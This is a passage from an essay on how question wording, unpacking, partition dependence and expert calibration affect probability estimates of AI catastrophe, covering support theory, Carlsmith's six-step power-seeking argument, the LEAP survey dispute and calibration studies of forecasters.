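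Unpacking an outcome means naming its parts. Tversky and Koehler thought it could remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make familiar ones more vivid. A reminder can improve an estimate, but extra vividness is not a good reason to change one because it adds no information.

The theory also predicts that separate estimates for three or more rival outcomes will add up to more than 100%. For example, three outcomes might each have a support of 1. When Farah judges one of them, she lumps the other two together as "something else", which might have a support of only 1.5 instead of 2. She then gives the outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%. If she judges all three this way, her estimates add up to 120%.

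The table shows three experiments that Tversky and Koehler ran, discussed, or later worked on with the doctor Donald Redelmeier. The right-hand column gives the sum of the probabilities of the named parts.

| Outcome | Who answered | As one category | As several named parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death has a natural cause | Stanford students | 58% | 73% |
| A death has an unnatural cause | Stanford students | 32% | 53% |
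| A car won't start for some reason other than the battery, fuel system or engine | car mechanics | 22% | 44% |
| A patient's stomach pain comes from neither gastroenteritis nor an ectopic pregnancy | doctors at Stanford | 50% | 69% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, so they surely knew that a faulty starter or ignition can stop a car. They still gave such causes half as much probability when the list left them out as when it included them. Similarly, the doctors knew about appendicitis but gave too little weight to it and other unlisted illnesses when they judged the probability of "none of the above".

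Redelmeier's team also described a patient with a heart attack to doctors in Tel Aviv. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, which ranged from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. Fox and Tversky asked basketball fans for the chance that each of the eight remaining teams would win the 1995 NBA championship, and the answers added up to about 240%. When the fans judged the chance that the winner would come from each of the two conferences, the total was close to 100%.

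For AI, adding up separate estimates for plague, war, takeover and other disasters could give a total far higher than the same person's estimate for "an AI catastrophe". The difference would show that at least one of the figures is wrong, but not which one. In the deaths experiment, unpacking moved the estimate for natural causes towards the true share of about 92%. But it also raised the estimate for unnatural causes from 32% to 53%, further from the true share of about 8%.

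Adding details to an event can raise estimates of its probability even when they narrow the event. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the second event can't happen without the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe. Naming a cause may have had the same effect in the AI Impacts question about losing control of AI.

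### When unpacking fails or backfires

Unpacking can also lower estimates. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that the effect depends on which parts the question names. Their participants estimated the chance that a person would die of disease. Listing common causes, such as heart disease and cancer, made little difference. Listing less typical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, lowered the estimate, even though the list ended with "any other disease". Those participants had presumably thought mostly about the less typical causes listed and neglected heart disease.

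This is a problem for the original version of support theory, in which naming parts can't reduce support. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky had already weakened the theory in 1997, but their version doesn't predict a fall either. It does allow the support for a phrase that names several parts to be smaller than the total support for the parts taken separately. So a survey that asks for one probability for a long description will probably show a smaller effect than one that asks about each part and adds up the answers.

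Probability estimates for rival outcomes can also add up to less than 100%. Laura Macchi and colleagues asked some people for the chance that gasoline freezes at a higher temperature than alcohol, and others for the chance that alcohol freezes at a higher temperature than gasoline. They told both groups that the two freezing points differ, so the average answers should have added up to 100%, but the total was lower. Most people know little about either freezing point, so they see little evidence for either statement and give both a low probability.

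These results make it hard to predict how unpacking would affect p(doom). A list of familiar dangers such as war and cyberattacks might raise it. A list of strange ones, such as an AI that builds microscopic factories, might lower it, because people who find those examples silly may think less about ordinary war. People who know little about AI might assign low probabilities to both "alignment will prove easy" and "alignment will prove hard". A researcher could test the effect of examples by asking randomly assigned groups to estimate the probability of the same catastrophe, described with no examples, familiar examples or strange ones. Each list would need to end with a catch-all so that all three groups judged the same event.

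### The pull towards equal shares

The number of categories can affect answers whatever the categories contain. In 2005 the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggested that people who divide 100% among several outcomes start with equal shares, then adjust too little towards what they believe. They called the result partition dependence. A simple formula describes it:

p = w/n + (1 − w)q

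Here q is the person's belief about one category, n is the number of categories, and p is the answer they give. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how far the answer shifts from q toward an equal share, 1/n. If w is 0, people report what they believe, and if w is 1, they give every category the same probability.

Suppose Farah believes a disaster has a 5% chance, but her answer gives a weight of w = 0.3 to an even split across the categories and 0.7 to her belief. With two categories, "disaster" and "no disaster", she answers 0.3/2 + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%. With five categories, one of which is disaster, she answers 0.3/5 + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. The first answer is almost twice the second, although her belief is the same.

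The wording of a question can suggest categories without listing them. Fox and Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. In one version, people judged whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. In the other, they judged whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven, one for each day. People gave higher probabilities with the first wording, as they would if some started from 1/2 and others from 1/7.

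Fox and Clemen found partition dependence in five studies. People who knew more about a subject showed less of it, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people, still showed some. Earlier researchers had explained the mechanics' answers by saying that people forget unlisted possibilities, but forgetting did not fully explain the effect. In 2013 Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues also found partition dependence in the prices of prediction markets, where traders lose money when they are wrong, so paying survey respondents for accuracy would probably not remove it.

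### Three or five alignment outcomes

A question about alignment could list three outcomes, like Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, or five, like the AI Impacts question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. The table shows what Farah would report in each case, and what would happen if the survey's designers split disaster into several categories. The weight of 0.3 is only an illustration.

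| Categories offered | Calculation | Reported chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster or no disaster | 0.3/2 + 0.7 × 5% | 18.5% |
| Disaster and two other outcomes | 0.3/3 + 0.7 × 5% | 13.5% |
| Disaster and four other outcomes | 0.3/5 + 0.7 × 5% | 9.5% |
| Three kinds of disaster and two other outcomes | 3 × 0.3/5 + 0.7 × 5% | 21.5% |

The last two rows both have five categories, but the answers differ by 12 percentage points. A designer could get an alarming result by listing extinction, harsh AI rule and loss of control separately and grouping all good futures together, or a reassuring result by doing the opposite. Even an honest designer has to divide the future somehow, and any division will influence the answers.

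Partition dependence also makes people seem to agree more than they do. Suppose George thinks disaster is 90% likely. With five categories, he answers 0.3/5 + 0.7 × 90% = 69%, while Farah answers 9.5%. Their answers differ by only 59.5 points, although their beliefs are 85 points apart. The gap shrinks by the same 30% for any number of categories, as long as both see the same list and have the same w.

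An answer to a question with five categories can't be lower than w/5, because the belief q can't be negative. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 42% of the AI researchers gave less than 5% to "extremely bad". If the formula is right, w was below 0.25 for each of them and zero for anyone who answered 0%, so the pull of equal shares was fairly weak for many researchers.

Partition dependence could still have been strong for others. The mean answer was 9% for the "extremely bad" category and 16.2% for the broadest question about extinction or disempowerment, which was answered in a blank box. A blank box in effect offers two categories, that the event happens or that it doesn't. With w = 0.24 and a belief of 5.5%, the formula gives 16.2% for two categories and 9% for five, so partition dependence could explain the whole gap. This is weak evidence that it does, because a formula with two adjustable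 numbers can fit many pairs of results, and the two questions also differed in their outcomes and conditions.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

Dividing a disaster into different routes tends to raise its estimated total probability. Dividing one route into steps that must all happen can lower the estimate, because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. The best-known example in AI is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

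| Step | Carlsmith's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the power they could gain, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
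| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do very large damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note to the report's abstract raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Raising the third step from 40% to 80% would double the total, but so would many combinations of smaller increases to several steps.

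The list removes much of the linguistic uncertainty in p(doom) by including a deadline, a description of the AI systems and a separate step for whether losing power would be a catastrophe. The third step is close to a definition of alignment difficulty, although "much harder" has borderline cases. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for the argument still ended up far apart. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%, almost four million times as high. Some of them may have read "much harder" differently, but no plausible difference in reading could account for a gap of that size, so the reviewers mostly disagreed about the world.

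Critics object that long chains push estimates down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A single surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, but people who estimate each step separately can easily forget to account for earlier successes. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably strong, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

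People may also hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Suppose someone believes that each of six steps is 90% likely given the ones before, which implies a 0.9⁶ = 53% chance that all six happen. If they treat each step as a question with two categories and give an even split between them a weight of w = 0.3, they answer 0.3/2 + 0.7 × 90% = 78% each time. Multiplying those answers gives 0.78⁶ = 23%, less than half of the 53% that their beliefs imply.

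However, this pull lowers estimates only for steps that the person thinks are more likely than not, and raises the others. Two of Carlsmith's steps are at 40%, so in his case the errors would partly cancel. His 95% for the last step means that w can't have been above 0.1 if it was the same for every step. With w at 0.1, the beliefs behind his answers would be about 67%, 83%, 39%, 67%, 39% and 100%, which multiply to 5.6%, hardly different from 5.1%. If Carlsmith's first estimate was much too low, the pull of equal shares was probably not the main reason.

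Small errors change the total more when they all go in the same direction. Raising the probability of every step by 10 percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives a total of 12.7%, while lowering every step by 10 points gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third step should be 40% or 50%, so an estimate built this way should come with a wide range.

A chain of steps can also leave out some routes to the outcome. Power-seeking AI might cause a catastrophe without following Carlsmith's six steps exactly, for instance if a system escapes before anyone decides to use it. His total also excludes disasters that people cause by deliberately misusing AI, so it isn't directly comparable with a p(doom) that covers all causes.

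The main reply to these objections is that people can check each step. Two reviewers who answer 1% and 50% have little to discuss if they compare only their totals. Comparing the steps may show that they disagree only about whether people could stop an AI system after its first serious attack, and they can then look for evidence about that. People can also use the steps to update the total as events happen. If the first two steps came true, Carlsmith's original figures for the other four would give about 10%, without any change in his views about alignment.

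This reply gives a convincing reason to write the steps down, but it doesn't show that their product is accurate. Someone who also estimates the total directly can at least notice a conflict. If their direct estimate is 30% and their steps multiply to 5%, they need to change a step, add a missing route or lower the direct estimate.

### LEAP's three scenarios

A dispute in late 2025 over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much can depend on the categories and on the exact question asked about them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey and its first results. The panel had 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

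One question in the first wave described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and cars can drive themselves anywhere a person could. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human workers, write a prize-winning novel and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. The instructions asked which scenario was the best match overall, to allow for mixed cases such as fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics.

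Soon after the results came out, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slowest scenario was very ambitious. The survey had no option for little or no progress. A respondent who expected AI to stall would have to choose "slow", and one who was unsure might assume that informed people expected at least that much progress. Bouchard would have preferred the lowest scenario to describe stagnation or modest improvement.

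Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the white paper, defended the design in the comments. He pointed out that "best match" covers worlds below the slow scenario and above the rapid one, and thought the panel could understand this. He argued that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that tired respondents also give worse answers. He said other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes, and this one was not meant to capture the extremes.

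Murphy's logic is sound because a stalled world resembles "slow" more than the other two scenarios, but it doesn't address the worry about anchoring. A respondent can understand that "slow" includes stagnation and still expect more progress after reading about robots that load dishwashers.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers didn't look distorted. The average for "slow" was 28%, so most respondents did not seem to regard that scenario as a very high bar. Bouchard correctly replied that nobody can measure a framing effect from one version of a question, just as nobody can tell whether a drug works without a control group. If the list of scenarios had made everyone more optimistic about progress, we would also expect a low figure for "slow".

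The partition formula gives a rough estimate of how much the number of options alone could change the answers. The averages were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". If w was 0.3, the underlying belief in "rapid" was (23 − 10)/0.7 = 18.6%. If the survey had offered a fourth scenario, "no progress", and beliefs had stayed the same, the answer for "rapid" would have been 0.3/4 + 0.7 × 18.6% = 20.5%, only 2.5 points lower. "No progress" would have received 7.5% even if every respondent thought it impossible. Any large distortion would therefore have to come from what the scenarios describe rather than their number.

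People also disagreed about what the descriptions meant. Bouchard thought "slow" described something close to human-level AI, while Murphy reported that some people thought the world had already reached it. The white paper's summary described the slow scenario as one in which "progress will plateau at close-to-current levels". Two respondents who expected the same progress could have chosen different scenarios because they had different opinions of the AI systems of 2025. One commenter suggested asking about current capabilities separately. Murphy said the team had tested this but that it made the survey longer.

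Part of the slow scenario soon looked less ambitious. In the spring of 2026, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. That was short of half of all eight-hour jobs, but it was a large step in that direction with more than four years left. The result is little evidence about household robots, which respondents also had to consider when choosing a scenario. The accuracy of the slow scenario's forecast can't show whether the wording affected the answers in 2025.

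### A share of panelists is not a probability

The more serious mistake was to read the 23% as the probability of rapid progress. The survey asked, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. The institute plans to put that choice to the panel, or a similar group of experts, in December 2030 and score the forecasts against the result.

A metaprediction is a forecast of what other people will answer, and researchers use one when the event is hard to score. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether "moderate" or "rapid" describes AI better, but anyone will be able to count the panel's answers. Metapredictions also let researchers reward people with unusual opinions for knowing what other experts think. Some scoring methods, such as peer prediction, reward people by comparing their answers with those of others when there is no outcome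 to check.

But a share of panelists is different from a probability. Bouchard noted that a person could answer 30% whether they thought there was a 51% or a 99% chance that 30% of panelists would choose "slow". Murphy and colleagues had nevertheless written in their original white paper that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

Another critic used an example to show how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert, Hannah, believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to pick "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then

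0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

So Hannah should answer 23% if asked whether AI progress will be rapid, and 36% if asked whether the panel will call it rapid. The second figure is higher because the panel could mistakenly call slow or moderate progress "rapid", and Hannah thinks there is a 77% chance that progress won't be rapid.

The actual question asked for the share of panelists who would choose "rapid", not the chance of a collective verdict. Suppose Hannah expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. She thinks there is a 23% chance that the share will be 90% and a 77% chance that it will be 20%. She could give only one number in the survey, and the best one depends on how the institute will score it.

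Under squared-error scoring, the penalty is the square of the distance between her answer x and the true share. Her expected penalty is

0.23 × (x − 0.9)² + 0.77 × (x − 0.2)²

This is smallest at the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, which is again 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. Under absolute-error scoring, the penalty is the distance itself, and the best answer is 20%. If Hannah moves up one point from 20%, she has a 77% chance of ending up one point further from the truth and a 23% chance of ending up one point closer. The same is true of every further point up to 90%.

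| Hannah's answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.161 |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.177 |
| 36% | 0.087 | 0.247 |

Her real belief about AI, 23%, is not the best answer under either rule. LEAP scores questions of this type by squared error, so an expert who understood this and wanted a good score would report the average share they expected.

Probably not many did. The question and its scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one respondent later said publicly that they had misread it. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped a different question, about AI in schools, because respondents interpreted it in opposing ways. Some experts probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, others the probability of the panel's verdict, and others a share.

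This makes it hard to infer people's average belief in rapid progress from the 23%. If everybody answered the question about AI that the white paper's wording implied, that average was 23%. If everybody gave an expected share, and thought the panel would behave as Hannah does, an answer of 23% implies a belief of only (23 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 4%. If they expected a more reliable panel, with 95% choosing "rapid" when progress is rapid and 5% when it isn't, the implied belief is (23 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 20%.

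Bouchard also compared the question with asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all experts will agree on whether it has, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. For someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51%, the best answer is 100% under absolute error but about 51% under squared error. A metaprediction scored by squared error is therefore a good substitute for a probability when nearly everyone will recognise the outcome, but a poor one for vague scenarios, which are the main reason for using metapredictions.

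By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the white paper and its online announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". This is accurate but much less interesting to anyone who wants to know what will happen to AI. A better survey would ask experts for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for the share of panelists they expect to choose it. The first answer would show what they believe, and the institute could score the second.

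### What changed after the correction

In a 2026 wave of the survey, the institute asked about the panel's verdict more clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the probability panelists gave that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI by how well AI performs non-physical work. The median expert said 80%.

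This is the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't, so respondents don't have to reduce several possible shares to one number. It is still not the probability of AGI, because someone who is certain that AGI will arrive but expects experts to argue about the definition for decades should give less than 100%. The institute nevertheless writes in its heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100. The article also contains two definitions. The main one requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a footnote mentions a higher standard for human performance, outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

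The original confusion seems to have reappeared in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which used the same three scenarios in a survey of economists and other groups. The paper describes the answers as each person's subjective probability that the world will end up in each scenario, and reports that the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. However, respondents were told to consider both the level of AI capabilities in 2030 and how much experts might disagree about it. Expert disagreement matters for predicting a panel's answers but has nothing to do with how capable AI will be.

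This could affect one of the paper's main findings, that economists disagree mostly about what powerful AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI will improve. Suppose two economists put the chance of rapid progress at 10% and 60%. If both report expected shares, and both have Hannah's view of the panel, they will answer 27% and 62%. Their disagreement about AI progress will appear to be 35 points instead of 50, while their disagreement about the economy is unchanged. The finding may still be right, but such answers would tend to overstate how much of the disagreement is about the economy.

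Respondents were also shown how the earlier panel had answered, including an average of 22.3% for "rapid". If this had been a strong anchor, most answers should have been near it, but the median among economists and AI experts together was only 10%, compared with 20% among LEAP's own experts in early 2026. This is some evidence against strong anchoring, though the two surveys had different mixtures of experts and ran at partly different times. We can't tell whether the median would otherwise have been 5% or 15%, because no group answered the same survey without seeing the earlier averages.

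Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP included tests of framing and of how it collects answers, and that the Forecasting Research Institute would publish more about them. No results seem to have appeared yet. Neither the institute's article on AGI timelines nor its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which uses the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions for forecasts of catastrophe, includes any. A useful test would randomly assign half the panel to see the original three scenarios and the other half to see a list that also includes stagnation. If the share for "rapid" fell by about 2 or 3 points, the number of options could explain it. A fall of 10 points would suggest that the original scenarios had changed what people expected from AI.

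## How well calibrated experts are in other fields

An expert could give the same answer to every wording of a question about AI and still be wrong. Nobody can check estimates of extinction against outcomes, but researchers have checked experts' probabilities in several other fields. The experts' calibration ranged from very good to terrible, and the differences between fields give some idea of what to expect from forecasts about alignment.

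### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its rain forecasts nationwide since 1965. For *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) had 14 forecasters in St. Louis make 771 sets of forecasts over one winter. Each set covered a 12-hour period and included the chance of rain or snow at particular gauges and the chance that at least one of 20 gauges around the city would record any.

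*Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes an experiment in Denver. Two forecasters gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. Two others gave the probability that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width around their best guess.

| Forecast | Average stated probability | How often it happened |
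|---|---|---|
| Rain or snow at a given point in St. Louis | 23% | 23% |
| Rain or snow anywhere in the St. Louis area | 24% | 33% |
| Denver temperature within the forecaster's 50% range | 50% | 45% |
| Denver temperature within the forecaster's 75% range | 75% | 73% |
| Denver temperature within a range of 5°F | 60% | 46% |
| Denver temperature within a range of 9°F | 80% | 66% |

The St. Louis forecasters did very well at forecasting rain at a single point, which they did every working day. They did much worse at forecasting rain anywhere in the area on the same days. In 89% of the sets, they gave the whole area the same probability as the highest they had given any of the five gauges. That is right only if it never rains in the area without raining at that gauge. Every response sheet included the definitions, so unclear wording can't easily explain the mistake. A more likely explanation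 is that the Weather Service normally checked forecasts against one official gauge, so the forecasters had years of feedback on point forecasts but none on area forecasts.

Even these professionals disagreed about what a "chance of rain" should mean. In a survey of almost 700 of them, 40% preferred the official definition, which is the average chance of rain across the points in the area, and 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Some admitted to using unofficial definitions in their forecasts.

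The poor results for fixed ranges in Denver may be due to the two forecasters rather than the method. Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. More recent records are good but not perfect. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million American forecasts against reports from 734 weather stations. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time. The channel also avoided saying 50%, because its staff believed viewers would take it as an admission of ignorance.

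The Weather Service's forecasts for three days ahead were less informative than those for the next day, but about as well calibrated. Forecasters who know little about a particular day's weather can stay calibrated by giving a probability close to the usual frequency of rain. People who know little about superintelligence can't do the same, because there is no usual frequency for its outcomes.

### Doctors and engineers

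Doctors also see many similar cases, but they often overestimate the probability of disease. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009) studied doctors at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, although they had a good sense of which symptoms were stronger evidence.

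A newer survey found the same problem when 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants in eight US states estimated the chance of disease in four imaginary cases (the limbic, *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*). Senior doctors put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive chest X-ray, when the medical evidence supports 46–65%, and at 50% after a negative one, when the evidence supports 10–19% (AuntMinnie, *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*).

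Poor feedback is one possible reason. If a patient takes antibiotics and recovers, the doctor may never learn whether the illness was pneumonia. Doctors may also mix up how likely a disease is with how bad it would be to miss it, and say "95%" when they mean "treat this". People who give a p(doom) could do the same. Someone who thinks a 3% chance of extinction justifies drastic action might say 20% to get others to act.

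Engineers have erred in the other direction, by being overconfident. In 1976 Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported on seven well-known geotechnical engineers who had predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. Their errors were probably related because they all judged the same embankment, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than that figure suggests.

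People are often overconfident in their estimates. Plous's *Overconfidence* cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgements in which people gave ranges they thought were 98% likely to contain the right answer. The ranges missed 32% of the time instead of 2%. Plous also reports that NASA officially put the risk of a catastrophic space shuttle failure at 1 in 100,000 launches before Challenger exploded on the 25th mission. If NASA's figure had been right, the chance of a disaster within 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster.

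### Intelligence analysts and political experts

Political forecasts resemble forecasts about AI more closely, because each event is more or less unique. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. One typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start an offensive war within six months.

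The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases, the outcome they considered more likely was the one that occurred. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always gave the overall frequency of events as the probability. Their main fault was underconfidence, since their forecasts should have been closer to 0% or 100%.

Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this underconfidence by reading each number as a more extreme one, for example 75% as 90%. The average gap between stated probabilities and frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The same correction turns 10% into 0%. That reduces the average gap for ordinary political events, but it would be reckless to apply it to a 10% chance of extinction.

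Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that 284 political experts were overconfident in forecasts made over about two decades. They did better than undergraduates but worse than the best statistical models. According to Mandel and Barnes, the forecasts of Tetlock's best forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the Canadian analysts explained 76%.

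The analysts chose what to forecast, so their questions may have been easier, but they also did well on the forecasts that expert coders rated as harder. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics were the main reason. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts did better than Tetlock's experts because they were held accountable. They had to defend their judgements to sceptical managers, while Tetlock's experts knew that their answers would be anonymous.

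Although these analysts were trying to be specific, they worded about 20% of their numerical forecasts too loosely for the researchers to say clearly whether the event had happened.

### What well-calibrated experts have in common

The best-calibrated experts tend to judge many similar cases, get quick and clear feedback, and forecast sharply defined events. Weather forecasters have all three advantages. So do expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, whom Plous mentions as other groups with little or no overconfidence.

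Forecasts of alignment failure do badly on each count. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so there are no past cases of one escaping control or staying under it. Developers have seen many smaller failures in existing models, but it is unclear how similar those are. Feedback on an estimate for 2100 will come too late to help the person who gave it. Even if feedback came sooner, precautions would make it hard to interpret, as with the patient on antibiotics. If a company delays a model because of a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been wrong or the delay may have prevented one. Defining the question more sharply is the easiest improvement to make, but it may leave out much of what people fear.

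These conditions are not strictly necessary, since the Canadian analysts were well calibrated without regular feedback on their accuracy. But they forecast events no more than about a year away, in regions they had studied for years, and many of those events resembled earlier wars, elections and alliances.

Reading more about a subject doesn't make up for missing feedback. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, from undergraduates to clinical psychologists, a four-part case study of a patient. After the first part, they answered 26% of questions about him correctly and were 33% confident on average. As they read on, they became much more confident but not significantly more accurate, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. Someone who has read a hundred essays about AI risk could also have gained confidence without becoming more accurate.

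### Checking a probability of one in a thousand

Even a long record provides little evidence about whether very small probabilities are well calibrated. Bickel and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a standard formula for chance variation works well when N × p × (1 − p) is more than 10, where N is the number of forecasts and p is the probability they state. This is a reasonable minimum for checking calibration too, because when p is small it requires enough forecasts to expect about ten events.

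| Stated probability | Forecasts needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | about 110 | 11 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 30 million | about 300 million | 10 |

A person who made one forecast of 1 in 1,000 every day would need 27 years to make 10,000 of them, and even then the check would be rough. The formula says that the observed frequency should fall, 99% of the time, within

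p ± 2.576 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

For 10,000 forecasts of 1 in 1,000, that means 2 to 18 events. A forecaster whose "1 in 1,000" events happen 1 time in 600 would probably pass.

Larger errors show up sooner, but they can still go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose Irene is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 forecasts between 10% and 90%, but she also gives 0.1% to 100 unlikely events that each have a 1% chance, underestimating their probability by a factor of ten. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happens. Her record would then look flawless, and anyone who trusted her when she gave 0.1% to a catastrophe would be badly misled.

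Good calibration in the middle of the scale doesn't establish good calibration near zero. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which Plous describes, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Their odds were fairly accurate up to about 3 to 1 (75%). But they were right only 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85–90% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more.

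The Canadian analysts' record is similarly limited. Their scale had no values between 0% and 10%, so the record can't show whether they could tell a 5% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against basing policy on these numbers, though they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They start from the premise that a government needs to justify a policy to those whose freedom it restricts, such as companies that want to release their models openly. If the policy rests on a probability, the government has to be able to explain where the probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see three possible sources and reject each for AI extinction.

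One basis for a probability estimate is how often similar events have happened in the past. Statisticians call those similar events a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that similarity is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent than even the collapse of the Soviet Union was.

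A probability can also come from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining source is the judgement of someone with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting elections would not make us believe a forecaster who said aliens were about to land, and that human extinction caused by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have practised on. They add that ordinary scoring rules can't be used to tell whether someone overestimates rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same forecasts but never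 goes below 1%. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

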